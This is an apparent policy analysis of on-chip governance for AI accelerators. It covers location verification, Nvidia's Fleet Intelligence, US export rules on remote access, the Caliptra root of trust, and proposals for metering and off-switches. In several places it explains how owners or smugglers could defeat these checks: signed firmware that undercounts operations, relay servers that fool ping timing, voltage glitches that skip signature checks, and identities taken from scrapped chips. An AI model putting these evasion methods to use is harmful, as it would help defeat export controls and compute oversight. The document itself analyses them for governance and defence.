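In July 2025 the SIA and TechNet, another industry group, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the Chip Security Act. In their letter, which Transformer quotes, they called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. They warned that the measures could cost too much and still fail.

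The objection about feasibility has since weakened. Grunewald says that modern chips can already prove their identity cryptographically, and researchers have demonstrated timed location checks on H100s. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that also funds Transformer's publisher, cites Nvidia's own documents as evidence that the processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS estimated that a full system could take as little as six months to implement. Fleet Intelligence is now a working product, which refutes the claim that country-level location is impossible. It doesn't answer the objection that the technology is "untested", because nobody has shown that this software would withstand an owner who wants to deceive it.

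The security objection is that any built-in control gives attackers a way in. Nvidia made this case in August 2025, arguing that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor. Transformer replies that timed location checks need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. This is a good answer for location checks, but it would not cover the stricter bill that Foster plans for 2027. Under that bill, advanced chips would need a licence to operate, which would have to be verified before a chip could connect, and whoever holds the signing keys would have an off switch.

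Opponents also argue that foreign customers will not trust tracked chips and will turn to Chinese ones, which would undermine the administration's aim of having the world build on American technology. The usual reply is that buyers have little choice because Huawei remains far behind in quality and scale. That reply was strong in 2025, but it depends on Huawei staying far behind. More direct evidence comes from Richard Rudometkin, sales chief at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped customers get approval to buy. He is one reseller, speaking on the day of the announcement, and his customers may feel differently, but his answer suggests that buyers will accept tracking to get chips they could not otherwise have.

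### Would a lone adopter want its rivals bound?

A vendor that adopts a governance feature alone pays for it and may lose customers to rivals that have not. It might therefore prefer a rule on everyone. Let c be the cost of building and running the feature, r the profit lost to untracked American rivals, f the profit lost to foreign rivals such as Huawei, and g the value of the goodwill earned by going first. The vendor's position under each arrangement is then:

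| Arrangement | Gain or loss to the vendor |
|---|---|
| It adopts alone | g − c − r − f |
| A rule binds every American vendor | −c − f |
| Nobody adopts | 0 |

The vendor prefers a general rule to acting alone whenever r is greater than g. But it would rather have no feature at all than a general rule, unless the rule brings some benefit, such as easier export licences. If this is right, vendors will resist a mandate as long as they think they can avoid the feature, and will start asking for one only when the alternative is being the only vendor with the feature.

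Nvidia's conduct before November 2026 fits the first half of that prediction. The Chip Security Act would have bound its American rivals on the same terms, yet Nvidia declined to endorse the bill and its trade association opposed it. Nvidia's lobbying spending is weaker evidence, because much of it had another purpose. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a campaign, led by general counsel Tim Teter, to sell more chips to China. A company could want those sales without having a strong view on location checks.

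Since the announcement there have been only hints of the second half. Nvidia now says it trusts Congress to set "appropriate limits" on exports, and it supports legislation to put the new BIS rules on a firmer legal footing. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) went further: "I have come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling." He called for industry and government to work in partnership. This may mean that Nvidia wants other vendors to join it, but a chief executive under investigation might also say it to share the blame. Nvidia did not ask Congress to require location checks from AMD in either the testimony or the announcement.

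One company's history can't separate these explanations. The scandal, the new licensing rules and the advancing defence bill all reached Nvidia within a few weeks, and there is no similar vendor that avoided them to compare it with. Nvidia is also unusual because it sells about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so its customers have few alternatives and its r is probably small. AMD or a startup could lose far more by adopting the same software alone, so Nvidia's apparent willingness to take the risk is weak evidence that they would.

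A better test would come if Congress dropped the Chip Security Act from the final defence bill. Nvidia would then be left with a requirement that its American competitors do not share. If being alone is what hurts Nvidia, the company would probably start lobbying to restore the Act.

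## Chips that cloud companies design for themselves

Nvidia's tracking requirement leaves out the hyperscalers, and a law against smuggling could leave out the chips they design for themselves. The usual reason for leaving these chips out is that they go from the factory to the designer's own data centre and stay there. That was true of Google's TPUs until the second quarter of 2026, when Google began delivering some of them to customers' buildings. It still seems true of most custom chips. For chips that do stay in the designer's data centre, ordinary records and inspections can do most of what a chip feature would do against smuggling. They do much less to limit frontier training, because the company keeping the records may also be training the model.

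### Who holds the chips now

Google keeps most of its TPUs, either for its own products or to rent out through Google Cloud. A customer who rents a TPU sends work to it over a network and never touches the hardware. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) names the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the robot maker Boston Dynamics as TPU customers. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google had more than 100 "significant" TPU customers by October.

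On the same April call, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would start delivering TPUs to "a select group of customers in their own data centers". The first deliveries followed within three months. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, notes that Google neither described the terms nor named the recipients, who could be companies, governments or other cloud providers. Alphabet does call these deals hardware sales and counts them in its cloud unit's order backlog.

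Anthropic's TPU order includes both purchased and rented chips. SemiAnalysis reported in November 2025 that Anthropic would buy about 400,000 of the million TPUs outright, as finished racks from Broadcom, and rent the other 600,000 through Google Cloud. The two batches could contain identical chips, but Google would control only the rented ones.

Google's direct TPU sales are still small but may soon grow. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reports that Alphabet's finance chief expected the "vast majority" of the revenue from existing agreements to arrive in 2027. Morgan Stanley forecasts $84 billion in direct TPU sales that year, according to Jeong (정, 2026) in the Korean-language *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배*. Even at $42,000 a chip, the top of the price range for an Nvidia Blackwell, that would buy 2 million chips. Two million seventh-generation TPUs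 would amount to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, more than all the TPUs Google had at the end of 2025. The true number could be lower because the price of a TPU system also covers networking and software, and the forecast could be wrong.

Haranas reports that Google also has agreements under which Oracle and Crux AI, an infrastructure company, will offer TPU systems to their own customers. Google may then know that Oracle has the chips without knowing who is using them.

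Amazon mostly rents out its Trainium chips, as it does to Anthropic at the New Carlisle campus. Microsoft introduced its Maia chip to run AI services in its own data centres, so people who use those services may be using Maia without knowing it. Meta designed its MTIA chips mainly for selecting which posts and adverts people see. Neither Microsoft nor Meta appears to sell its chips to other companies.

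This could change quickly, as it did at Google. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* describes other cloud companies rapidly expanding their own chip programmes. A company with a good chip and spare supply has an obvious reason to sell some.

### The case for relying on operators

Four or five companies own nearly all the custom accelerators outside China. A regulator can write to each of them, and each has a legal department, audited accounts and much to lose from lying to the government. Nvidia's customers, by contrast, include resellers and shell companies that may not exist a year after the purchase.

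The sites are also hard to hide, because a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs a grid connection, planning permission and a lot of construction workers. Many tenants stay for years, which makes them easier to check. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said that five-year commitments make up most of the value of its infrastructure contracts (Haranas, *Google Cloud CEO*, 2026).

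A chip that its designer never sells also can't go missing through resale. Someone could still steal one, but a stolen TPU is probably harder to use than a stolen Nvidia chip. Kurian describes a TPU system as a combination of hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking, and a thief would need most of that to do anything useful with a large batch.

Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracks the location of its in-house AI chips for security purposes. The report did not establish that Google does this by timing signals, though people sometimes treat it as proof that ping-based location verification works at scale. Google would hardly need to time signals, because it knows which rack each machine is in and which cable connects it. The report is good evidence that an operator can keep an accurate inventory at low cost, but it does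 little to show that an outsider could locate a TPU whose owner wanted to hide it.

The case for relying on operators to catch diverted exports is strong when the chips are in the operator's own data centres. Google already knows where those TPUs are without a location feature, and the government could learn nearly as much from a periodic inventory with occasional inspections. The argument fails once a chip is in someone else's building, because a TPU in a customer's data centre in Jakarta poses much the same problem as an Nvidia chip there.

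### When the operator is the one to be limited

A rule on frontier training has to bind Google itself, because Google trains Gemini mainly on TPUs. Google's inventory would still be accurate, but a regulator would also need to know how many of the chips worked together, for how long and on what. Only Google can provide that information, and it might not want to share it.

Outsiders have little to check the answer against. Satellite images can be used to locate a site, but they are little help in counting the chips inside, as Epoch AI's overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 fleet shows. Amazon supplied the correction, and if it had understated its numbers, nobody outside could have shown this from the images.

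Training runs on rented chips are somewhat easier to monitor. Amazon runs the machines that Anthropic uses, so it could report a large training run even if Anthropic did not. Amazon is not neutral, since it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and earns money from the run. But both companies would have to cooperate to hide it, whereas Google would need no other company's help to hide a run on its own TPUs.

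A meter on a custom chip is no more informative than the operator's own report if the operator controls the meter. Google, for example, writes the TPU's firmware and presumably holds the keys that sign it. It could load firmware that counts only half the operations, sign the firmware as genuine, and produce a valid attestation. The meter would be more informative only if somebody else controlled the keys, or if outside experts examined the firmware and confirmed that the chips were running the version they examined.

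Inspections could help with this if the chips kept logs that the operator could not alter. Suppose Google used TPUs worth 145,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run the size of Grok 4's, out of a stock worth 3.7 million. That is a fraction p of about 3.9 per cent. An inspector who reads the logs of n chips drawn at random finds at least one that took part with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 75, this comes to 95 per cent. A few days' work could therefore expose a run that occupied tens of thousands of chips. But the inspector needs a complete list of chips to sample from, which inventories checked against factory records might provide. The sample is also nearly useless without trustworthy logs, because a TPU used to train a model looks the same as one used to answer search queries.

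### The November 2026 rules

The US government has begun to regulate operators directly. An interim final rule from BIS took effect on 19 November 2026, although BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule applies to advanced chips by export classification, so a custom accelerator that meets the definition counts the same as an Nvidia chip. Neither of the two parts relevant here requires a chip feature.

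Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. But according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. So a Chinese company that could not buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia could still rent the ones already there.

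The new rule narrows that gap by controlling the hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the test. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers used. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

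12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The same threshold is about 760 H100s or 330 seventh-generation TPUs, which is tiny by frontier standards. A customer with 760 H100s would need about 52 years to complete a training run that 145,000 of them could finish in 100 days.

The rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning facilities networked to share work as a unified whole, so operators cannot get around the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites. This could matter a great deal to Google, whose Virgo network, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, lets customers join a million accelerators across several sites into one supercomputer. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

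The rule also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. If a cloud company filled a data centre in Singapore with chips for European customers and later offered them to a Chinese developer, the switch could require a licence. Operators of data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain one. This is much firmer than the position in May 2026, when, under BIS guidance, "bona fide operators" of data centres did not have to stop using their chips for the time being. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the guidance did not define this term.

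To comply, operators have to know who their customers are. The rule calls for "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A location check would not help, since a rented chip is where it should be. A meter that counts operations would not be enough either, because the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), and the count doesn't show whether a chip was used to recommend videos or train a chatbot.

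The other part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It excludes shipments to users whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided the exporter reports them, which Stan says it must do monthly. Google can therefore send TPUs to its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, but sending them to a Singaporean bank requires one.

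This exclusion amounts to official acceptance of the case for relying on operators, at least for smuggling. It applies equally to an American neocloud's Nvidia chips, so it is not specific to custom chips. It also uses the user's nationality as a proxy for trustworthiness, which is reasonable for Google or Amazon but less so for a small American firm that nobody has inspected.

It is too early to say whether any of this works. The rule has been in force for just over two weeks, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Its basis may also be disputed, since Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

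### Comparing the alternatives

The government has used some of these methods before. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centres abroad apply for advance approval to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. A January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip exports to China required recipients, as a licence condition, to screen their customers and block unauthorised remote access. The table compares how far each method would go for chips that cloud companies design and operate.

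| Method | Catching diverted exports | Limiting or metering frontier training | Verifying an international agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Useful before a sale, and the main defence against disguised renters | Can identify outside developers, but not the operator's own runs | Little use, since the other side must trust the operator |
| Site inspection | Shows which chips are present that day | Shows how many chips there are, but not what they computed | Useful if each side can inspect the other |
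| Operator reporting | Probably enough while the designer keeps the chips | Gives the size of each run, on the operator's word | Weak without inspection |
| Chip features | Most useful after the chip leaves the designer's hands | Useful if the operator doesn't control the keys | Useful if both sides trust the keys |

To prevent diversion, reporting and a few inspections are the sensible choice for chips in their designer's own data centres, because these measures cost little and work with hardware already in place. This does not hold for chips that are sold, or for chips that Oracle or another provider operates without taking on the same reporting duties.

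None of the four methods is enough alone for frontier training. Reports are the natural place to start, since a regulator has to know what a company claims before checking whether it is true. Inspections can then verify the number of chips, and chip features could verify what those chips did. An international agreement would need the same combination, with inspectors both governments accept.

A law that exempted "custom chips" would use the wrong criterion, because the risk of diversion depends on who holds a chip, and that can change after it is made. Google could build a batch of TPUs for its own use and sell half of it a year later. It could add a software check then, but not a missing root of trust or tamper-resistant counter. A workable exemption would let designers leave a feature switched off while the chips stayed in their own data centres, but would still require the necessary hardware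 in every chip they might later sell.

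## A shared root of trust for all vendors

Putting the necessary hardware in every accelerator would be easier if all vendors could use one design, and they already can for some of the functions. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have jointly developed Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that lets a chip prove its identity and report what firmware it is running. Those two functions are most of what a chip needs for location verification. But Caliptra doesn't count a chip's operations and can't stop the chip when a licence runs out, so each vendor would still have to build new hardware for metering and licensing.

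Caliptra dates from 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog (Bryankel, 2025). Cloud companies buy chips from many suppliers, and each supplier had its own way of proving that a chip was genuine. The founders wanted one block that any designer could copy into a processor or a storage drive, according to the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*. They publish the hardware design and the firmware. Three of the four founders, Nvidia, Google and AMD, designed 92 per cent of the AI computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025, so a block they all used would cover most of the market.

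### How Caliptra works

The factory first burns a random secret, different for every chip, into one-way fuses. *Caliptra*, a specification from the open-hardware group CHIPS Alliance, requires the chip to store this secret in scrambled form. Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the secret only when the power comes on, derives the chip's first identity key from it, and immediately erases the readable copy, which software can never access.

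The chip first runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can alter after manufacture. This code checks the next piece of firmware for two signatures, one from the vendor and one from the chip's owner. It also compares the firmware's version number with a counter stored in fuses, so an owner cannot go back to an old version with a known vulnerability. Owners who manage versions another way can turn this protection off with another fuse.

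Before each layer of firmware starts, the layer below takes its fingerprint, or "measurement". Caliptra then uses the measurement to make a new secret:

next secret = HMAC(current secret, fingerprint of next firmware)

HMAC is a standard function that irreversibly mixes two inputs. Each layer derives a signing key from its own secret, so changing a single bit of the firmware produces a different key. Before handing over control, each layer signs a certificate for the next layer's key and passes on only that layer's secret. An attacker who takes over the top layer therefore cannot recover the keys beneath it.

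When a verifier sends a random number, the chip signs it with the last key in the chain and returns the certificates. The verifier can follow them from the vendor's certificate to the key that signed the reply, checking each layer's fingerprint against the approved list.

The report can also expose firmware that is no longer running. Suppose an owner updates a chip from version A to a flawed version B and then to a sound version C, all without a restart. Caliptra keeps a cumulative fingerprint of every version since power-on, and version B could add to it but not rewrite it. A verifier can compare the fingerprint with the update log and see that B ran. However, the fingerprint is lost when the chip loses power, so an owner could hide that B ran by switching the chip off and on again.

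### Versions and adopters

Caliptra 1.0, from March 2024, covers identity and measurement. In this "passive" arrangement, the rest of the chip's firmware reports its measurements to Caliptra, which signs them. Version 2.0, which CHIPS Alliance dates to July 2025, adds signatures designed to withstand quantum computers and an optional subsystem that controls how the whole chip starts, including which firmware may run. Version 2.1 followed in October 2025 with quantum-resistant key exchange and key management for storage drives. The 2.1 specification is still unfinished in places, and its table of fuses is marked as needing an update for version 2. In August 2026, CHIPS Alliance (2026) previewed version 2.2, which lets a chip load its firmware over USB.

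The block is small. Bryankel puts the complete version 2.1 subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates. Assuming four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, less than 0.01% of the 80 billion in an H100, though memory would add to the count.

It is unclear whether any AI accelerator now on sale contains Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024) names three companies that had built version 1 into products: AMD, ASPEED and Axiado. It doesn't name the products, and ASPEED and Axiado mainly make chips that manage and secure servers. Google was putting Caliptra into its own chips and asking suppliers to include it in CPUs and GPUs, according to Dark Reading's *Chip giants finalize spec to bake security into silicon*, so a TPU with Caliptra is plausible.

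Any company, including Amazon and Huawei, may use the design for free, but the four founders control its direction. They settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). A proposal to add a licence check to the shared design, for example, would need the support of three founders, and the resulting rule might bind all four.

### OpenTitan and proprietary designs

OpenTitan, a family of root-of-trust designs managed by the British non-profit lowRISC, is an open-source alternative to Caliptra with a wider range of uses. Caliptra is for data centres, while *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026) announces the newest OpenTitan design, which is for wearables and small connected devices. lowRISC has also worked with Google and Microsoft on testing for Caliptra 2.2, so the two projects are not really rivals.

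Most accelerators in use today have proprietary roots of trust. The H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, checks that its firmware is signed, and produces attestation reports, so it performs the same basic steps as Caliptra. But outsiders can't inspect the design, so they have to rely on Nvidia's account of it. Even one vendor may use several designs. In some of its switch systems, Nvidia keeps the identity key in a separate security chip for some components and inside the component itself for others, though all the certificates lead back to Nvidia's certificate authority.

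### Exchanging attestations between vendors

A regulator doesn't need every vendor to use the same block if all the blocks produce evidence in the same format. Two sets of open standards cover most of what this requires. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages one device uses to request another's certificates and signed measurements. RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines three roles: an attester produces evidence, a verifier evaluates it, and a third party, such as a regulator, relies on the result. A related format called CoRIM lets vendors publish the fingerprints of approved firmware for verifiers to compare with the evidence.

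Nvidia already uses both SPDM and CoRIM for several network cards and switches, as its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains. Caliptra can sign SPDM replies for the chip that contains it. So in principle, a single verification service could check chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google if each company gave it a root certificate and an up-to-date list of approved firmware.

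In practice the standards still leave gaps. In a June conference talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) said that implementations are inconsistent across the industry and that standards are missing for attestation policy, the rules for judging the evidence. They also said it is difficult to tie separate components into one trusted system. Without that tie, an attacker could substitute a genuine part from another machine or relay its responses. A server left in Malaysia could then supply the attestation evidence for chips in Shenzhen. Putting the root of trust on the same piece of silicon as the processor makes that substitution harder.

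Data-centre operators that want to install their own identity certificates in the chips they buy have so far needed a separate integration for each vendor. Engineers from Google and AMD have written a common method, which CHIPS Alliance expects to become part of SPDM 1.5.

### What each governance feature still needs

Location verification needs the least from the root of trust. Caliptra can already sign a fresh random number with a key that belongs to one chip. But its designers meant it for starting up and managing a chip, and the specification doesn't require fast cryptography. Requests go through a mailbox that serves one user at a time, so a ping may also have to wait for another request to finish.

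At the cautious signal speed of 300 km per millisecond, each unexplained millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the limit on the chip's distance. In the earlier Singapore example, that limit fell nearly 500 km short of Hainan, so with about 3 milliseconds of extra delay the test could no longer rule out Hainan. The verifier can send many pings and use only the fastest reply to filter out occasional delays. Vendors would still have to keep the route from the network to the block short and measure the minimum time a signature takes.

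Metering needs a trustworthy count of a chip's operations, and Caliptra has no suitable counter. It counts firmware versions and restarts, but the specification requires each bank of version fuses to count only to 64, which is far too low for metering. A running total in Caliptra's memory would disappear whenever the owner cut the power, so a meter also needs nonvolatile storage.

The H100 has counters for its operations and data traffic. However, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that engineers built them for debugging and that firmware can access them. If that firmware reported half the true number, Caliptra would still sign the wrong total. The specification lists manipulated measurements from the surrounding chip as a threat, which is a version of this problem, but gives no remedy alongside it. A vendor would therefore have to build counters that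 the rest of the chip cannot alter and connect them directly to the root of trust.

Licensing requires a chip that can stop itself. Attestation alone is not enough, because an attesting block can report that a permit has expired while the processor keeps running at full speed. Version 2 of Caliptra partly meets this requirement. Its subsystem sets a "GO" signal only after it has approved a piece of firmware, and a vendor can wire the chip so that the firmware cannot run without that signal. But the check happens when the firmware loads, and a 30-day permit has to expire while the chip is running. The vendor would have to add an allowance counter, a way to recognise used permits, and a lock on the arithmetic units. The specification leaves everything outside the subsystem to the chip's designer.

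Ansari's April 2026 paper rates the readiness of 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. The table lists its ratings alongside the missing parts.

| Feature | What Caliptra supplies | What each vendor must add | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A chip-specific key and a signature on a fresh number | A short route to the network and a known minimum signing time | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D |
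| Metering | A signature on the total | Protected operation counters and storage that survives a power cut | Requires R&D |
| Offline licensing | Signature checks and, in version 2, a gate on loading firmware | An allowance counter, a record of used permits and a lock on the processor | Requires R&D |

These ratings come from a review of published work, not from tests, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The rating for software location checks already looks slightly out of date, since Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available the following month. The mechanisms that Ansari considers deployable now are mostly administrative, such as cloud billing records, site inspections and export controls. On-chip meters and off-switches, which would be especially valuable for verifying a treaty, are among the least mature. Ansari rates an on-chip limit on high-speed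 links between chips as speculative.

### Designs that go further

Caliptra's threat model also excludes attackers who open the chip's package, which a smuggler with a laboratory might do. Three recent designs try to add the missing controls, and two of them also try to protect those controls from the chip's owner.

The broadest proposal is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes its two parts. A "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator and checks its activity against agreed rules, while a secure enclosure around the hardware either reveals tampering or responds to it by permanently disabling the accelerator. Revealing tampering is enough for checking past work, but a promise about future work requires disabling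 the accelerator, because an owner could otherwise break the promise openly and keep using the chips.

For robust guarantees, Petrie and Aarne favour placing the processor directly in the path of the accelerator's data, perhaps inside a modified network card. There it could enforce rules even if nothing inside the accelerator can be trusted. This design is attractive when there are many vendors, because one outside component might work with several companies' chips, and a third party might be able to build it without those companies' help. Ansari reports that the flexHEG designers recommend Caliptra or OpenTitan as a base for the processor, but warns that the processor would be a single point of failure. Nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the accelerator.

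Building the parts into the accelerator would be more secure than adding them afterwards, but much slower. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier work. If vendors had started in December 2026, the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, ending between August 2030 and late 2034. Firmware changes would be quicker, but they depend on the security already in the chip. With a well-timed jolt to the voltage, an attacker can make some chips skip the signature check and accept altered firmware.

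*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) takes the opposite approach and spreads the lock across the whole chip. It places thousands of tiny security blocks among the processor's circuits, each of which performs a simple but essential task, such as addition or sending data left or right. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero operations. The block issues a random number and receives a signed licence in return. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its task and the chip's calculations go wrong.

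An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block holds only the public key needed to check a licence, so there is no secret to steal. Petrie estimates fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Ansari thinks that limit is tight once the blocks include protection against voltage attacks and eavesdropping on power use. Even at four times the size, they would occupy only about 2 per cent, so area is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Every restart requires new licences for the entire chip, which may be a greater inconvenience.

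The third design slows a chip without stopping it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) want a way to restrain a misbehaving AI model while leaving other programs on the chip largely unaffected. They simulated an Nvidia A100 running language models and restricted its memory system. Cutting one measure of the shared cache to an eighth reduced performance by 80 per cent while the model was reading a prompt, but had almost no effect while it was writing the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond greatly slowed the writing but had little effect on the reading. The controls would need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

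A licensing scheme could use a similar throttle as a milder penalty than a shutdown. A smuggler whose chips lost 80 per cent of their speed would need five times as many to do the same work, which may be enough to deter smuggling. But the simulations covered models answering questions, not models being trained. Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the hardware and that a cryptographically checked signal triggers the slowdown. Some root of trust would have to check that signal, so the throttle could complement Caliptra but not replace it.

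### A common block and a common flaw

If every vendor copies the same root-of-trust block, one mistake in it could make every accelerator vulnerable at once. The risk is greatest in the boot code, because it is stored in read-only memory that nobody can patch after the chips have shipped.

Bryankel responds that a shared design gets more scrutiny than any company would give its own. Outside firms review Caliptra and mathematically verify parts of it, the founders' engineers test it separately, and the project publishes the results. Microsoft helped found the project and is not a neutral judge of it, but the project is open, so other people can check the work. Openness also helps attackers study the design, though that matters less if defenders find most of the flaws before the chips are made.

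Whether one design is safer than several also depends on what the feature is for. Suppose any design has a probability q of containing a serious flaw, and that flaws in separate designs are independent. With n designs on the market, the chance that at least one is flawed is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of five independent designs has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is 41 per cent. A smuggler can seek out chips with the flawed design, so five separate designs give him a much better chance than a single shared design would. A company that trains on its own chips can't switch designs so easily. Its chance of having a flawed meter is 10 per cent either way, but a flaw in a shared design would make every other company's meter fail too. The shared design therefore looks better for catching diverted exports, while the case for separate designs is stronger for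 limiting frontier training.

Petrie suggests getting some of both by putting several kinds of security block in every chip, each with different cryptography and a different physical layout. An attacker who found a flaw in one kind would still face the others. Caliptra does this on a small scale by requiring two different types of signature on its firmware, so breaking one type is not enough. Each vendor also signs with its own keys, so a stolen AMD key would not unlock Nvidia's chips.

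### Checking what the factory made

An open specification shows what a chip should contain, but a buyer or a foreign government still has to trust that the factory built it that way. Caliptra's specification explicitly excludes the foundry's integration work, physical countermeasures and certification. Installing the keys at the factory is a separate and serious problem, because an impostor who got a false identity certified during manufacture could pass every later check.

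Petrie replies that inspectors could audit the final design, then take apart a random sample of finished chips and photograph their circuits. If 1 per cent of the chips had been altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Inspecting that many would destroy roughly $10 million to $13 million worth of chips at Blackwell prices. A much smaller sample may be enough when the root of trust is on the main chip. The factory prints every copy from the same set of masks, so a back door in the masks would be in every chip, and inspectors could find it by carefully examining a few.

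That depends on the inspectors recognising a back door among tens of billions of transistors. Ansari considers this supply-chain tampering the most serious threat from a hostile state, since opening and altering chips one at a time is too slow to do on a large scale. An open design gives inspectors a reference to compare the photographs with, but only for the open part. Caliptra would occupy a tiny area of a large proprietary chip, and a hidden circuit elsewhere on the chip could feed it false measurements. Inspectors would need the vendor's confidential layouts to rule that out, and American companies are unlikely to give theirs to Chinese inspectors, or Huawei to American ones.

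## Testing whether different vendors' features are equally secure

Vendors already show confidential designs to testing laboratories, because many government buyers require a security certificate. But a regulator couldn't use any current certificate to determine whether a "verified location" from an AMD chip is as reliable as one from an Nvidia chip. The certificates cover how well a chip protects its keys, but not how precisely anyone can time its replies. Nvidia's H100 is also the only leading accelerator with a documented certificate.

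### What a verified location depends on

According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a paper on the flexHEG proposal, existing chips can support a location check, but better physical protection of the identity key would make the result much more trustworthy.

Protection varies even within one vendor's range. Nvidia has authenticated the firmware on its data-centre chips since the V100, and later generations added encrypted firmware and defences against deliberately induced faults. The H100 introduced a root of trust on the processor itself, which the older A100 lacks. Smugglers have taken both chips to China. Discarded chips are another weak point. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Maarten Bron of the test-equipment maker Keysight warns that somebody could extract the identifiers from a decommissioned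 chip and use them to impersonate it. So a vendor that cancels the identities of scrapped chips offers more assurance than one that doesn't, even if the silicon is the same.

The H100 appears to stop an owner from reinstalling old, flawed firmware, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges this protection probably not secure enough for verifying a treaty. Caliptra lets an owner turn this protection off, so two chips with the same root of trust can differ in whether it is active.

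Security also depends on who holds the keys and runs the servers. Nvidia's location system uses Nvidia's own servers, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a report from IAPS. Nvidia also signs the firmware and certifies the chips' keys, so a regulator has to trust Nvidia at every step. Another vendor could let an independent body run the servers.

A server's registered position can also be wrong. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test in which one of 169 responding internet probes had a wrong registered position and so produced a physically impossible result. Comparing that probe with the others exposed the error, but a vendor with only two or three servers might miss one like it.

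### Two vendors, one claim

Suppose honest replies from a chip at an approved site take between T_min and T. The verifier has to accept replies as slow as T, or it will reject honest chips. A smuggler can exploit that gap by leaving a relay at the approved site and moving the chip away along a fibre cable. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate how far the chip could go without failing the check:

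hidden distance = signal speed in fibre × (T − T_min) ÷ 2

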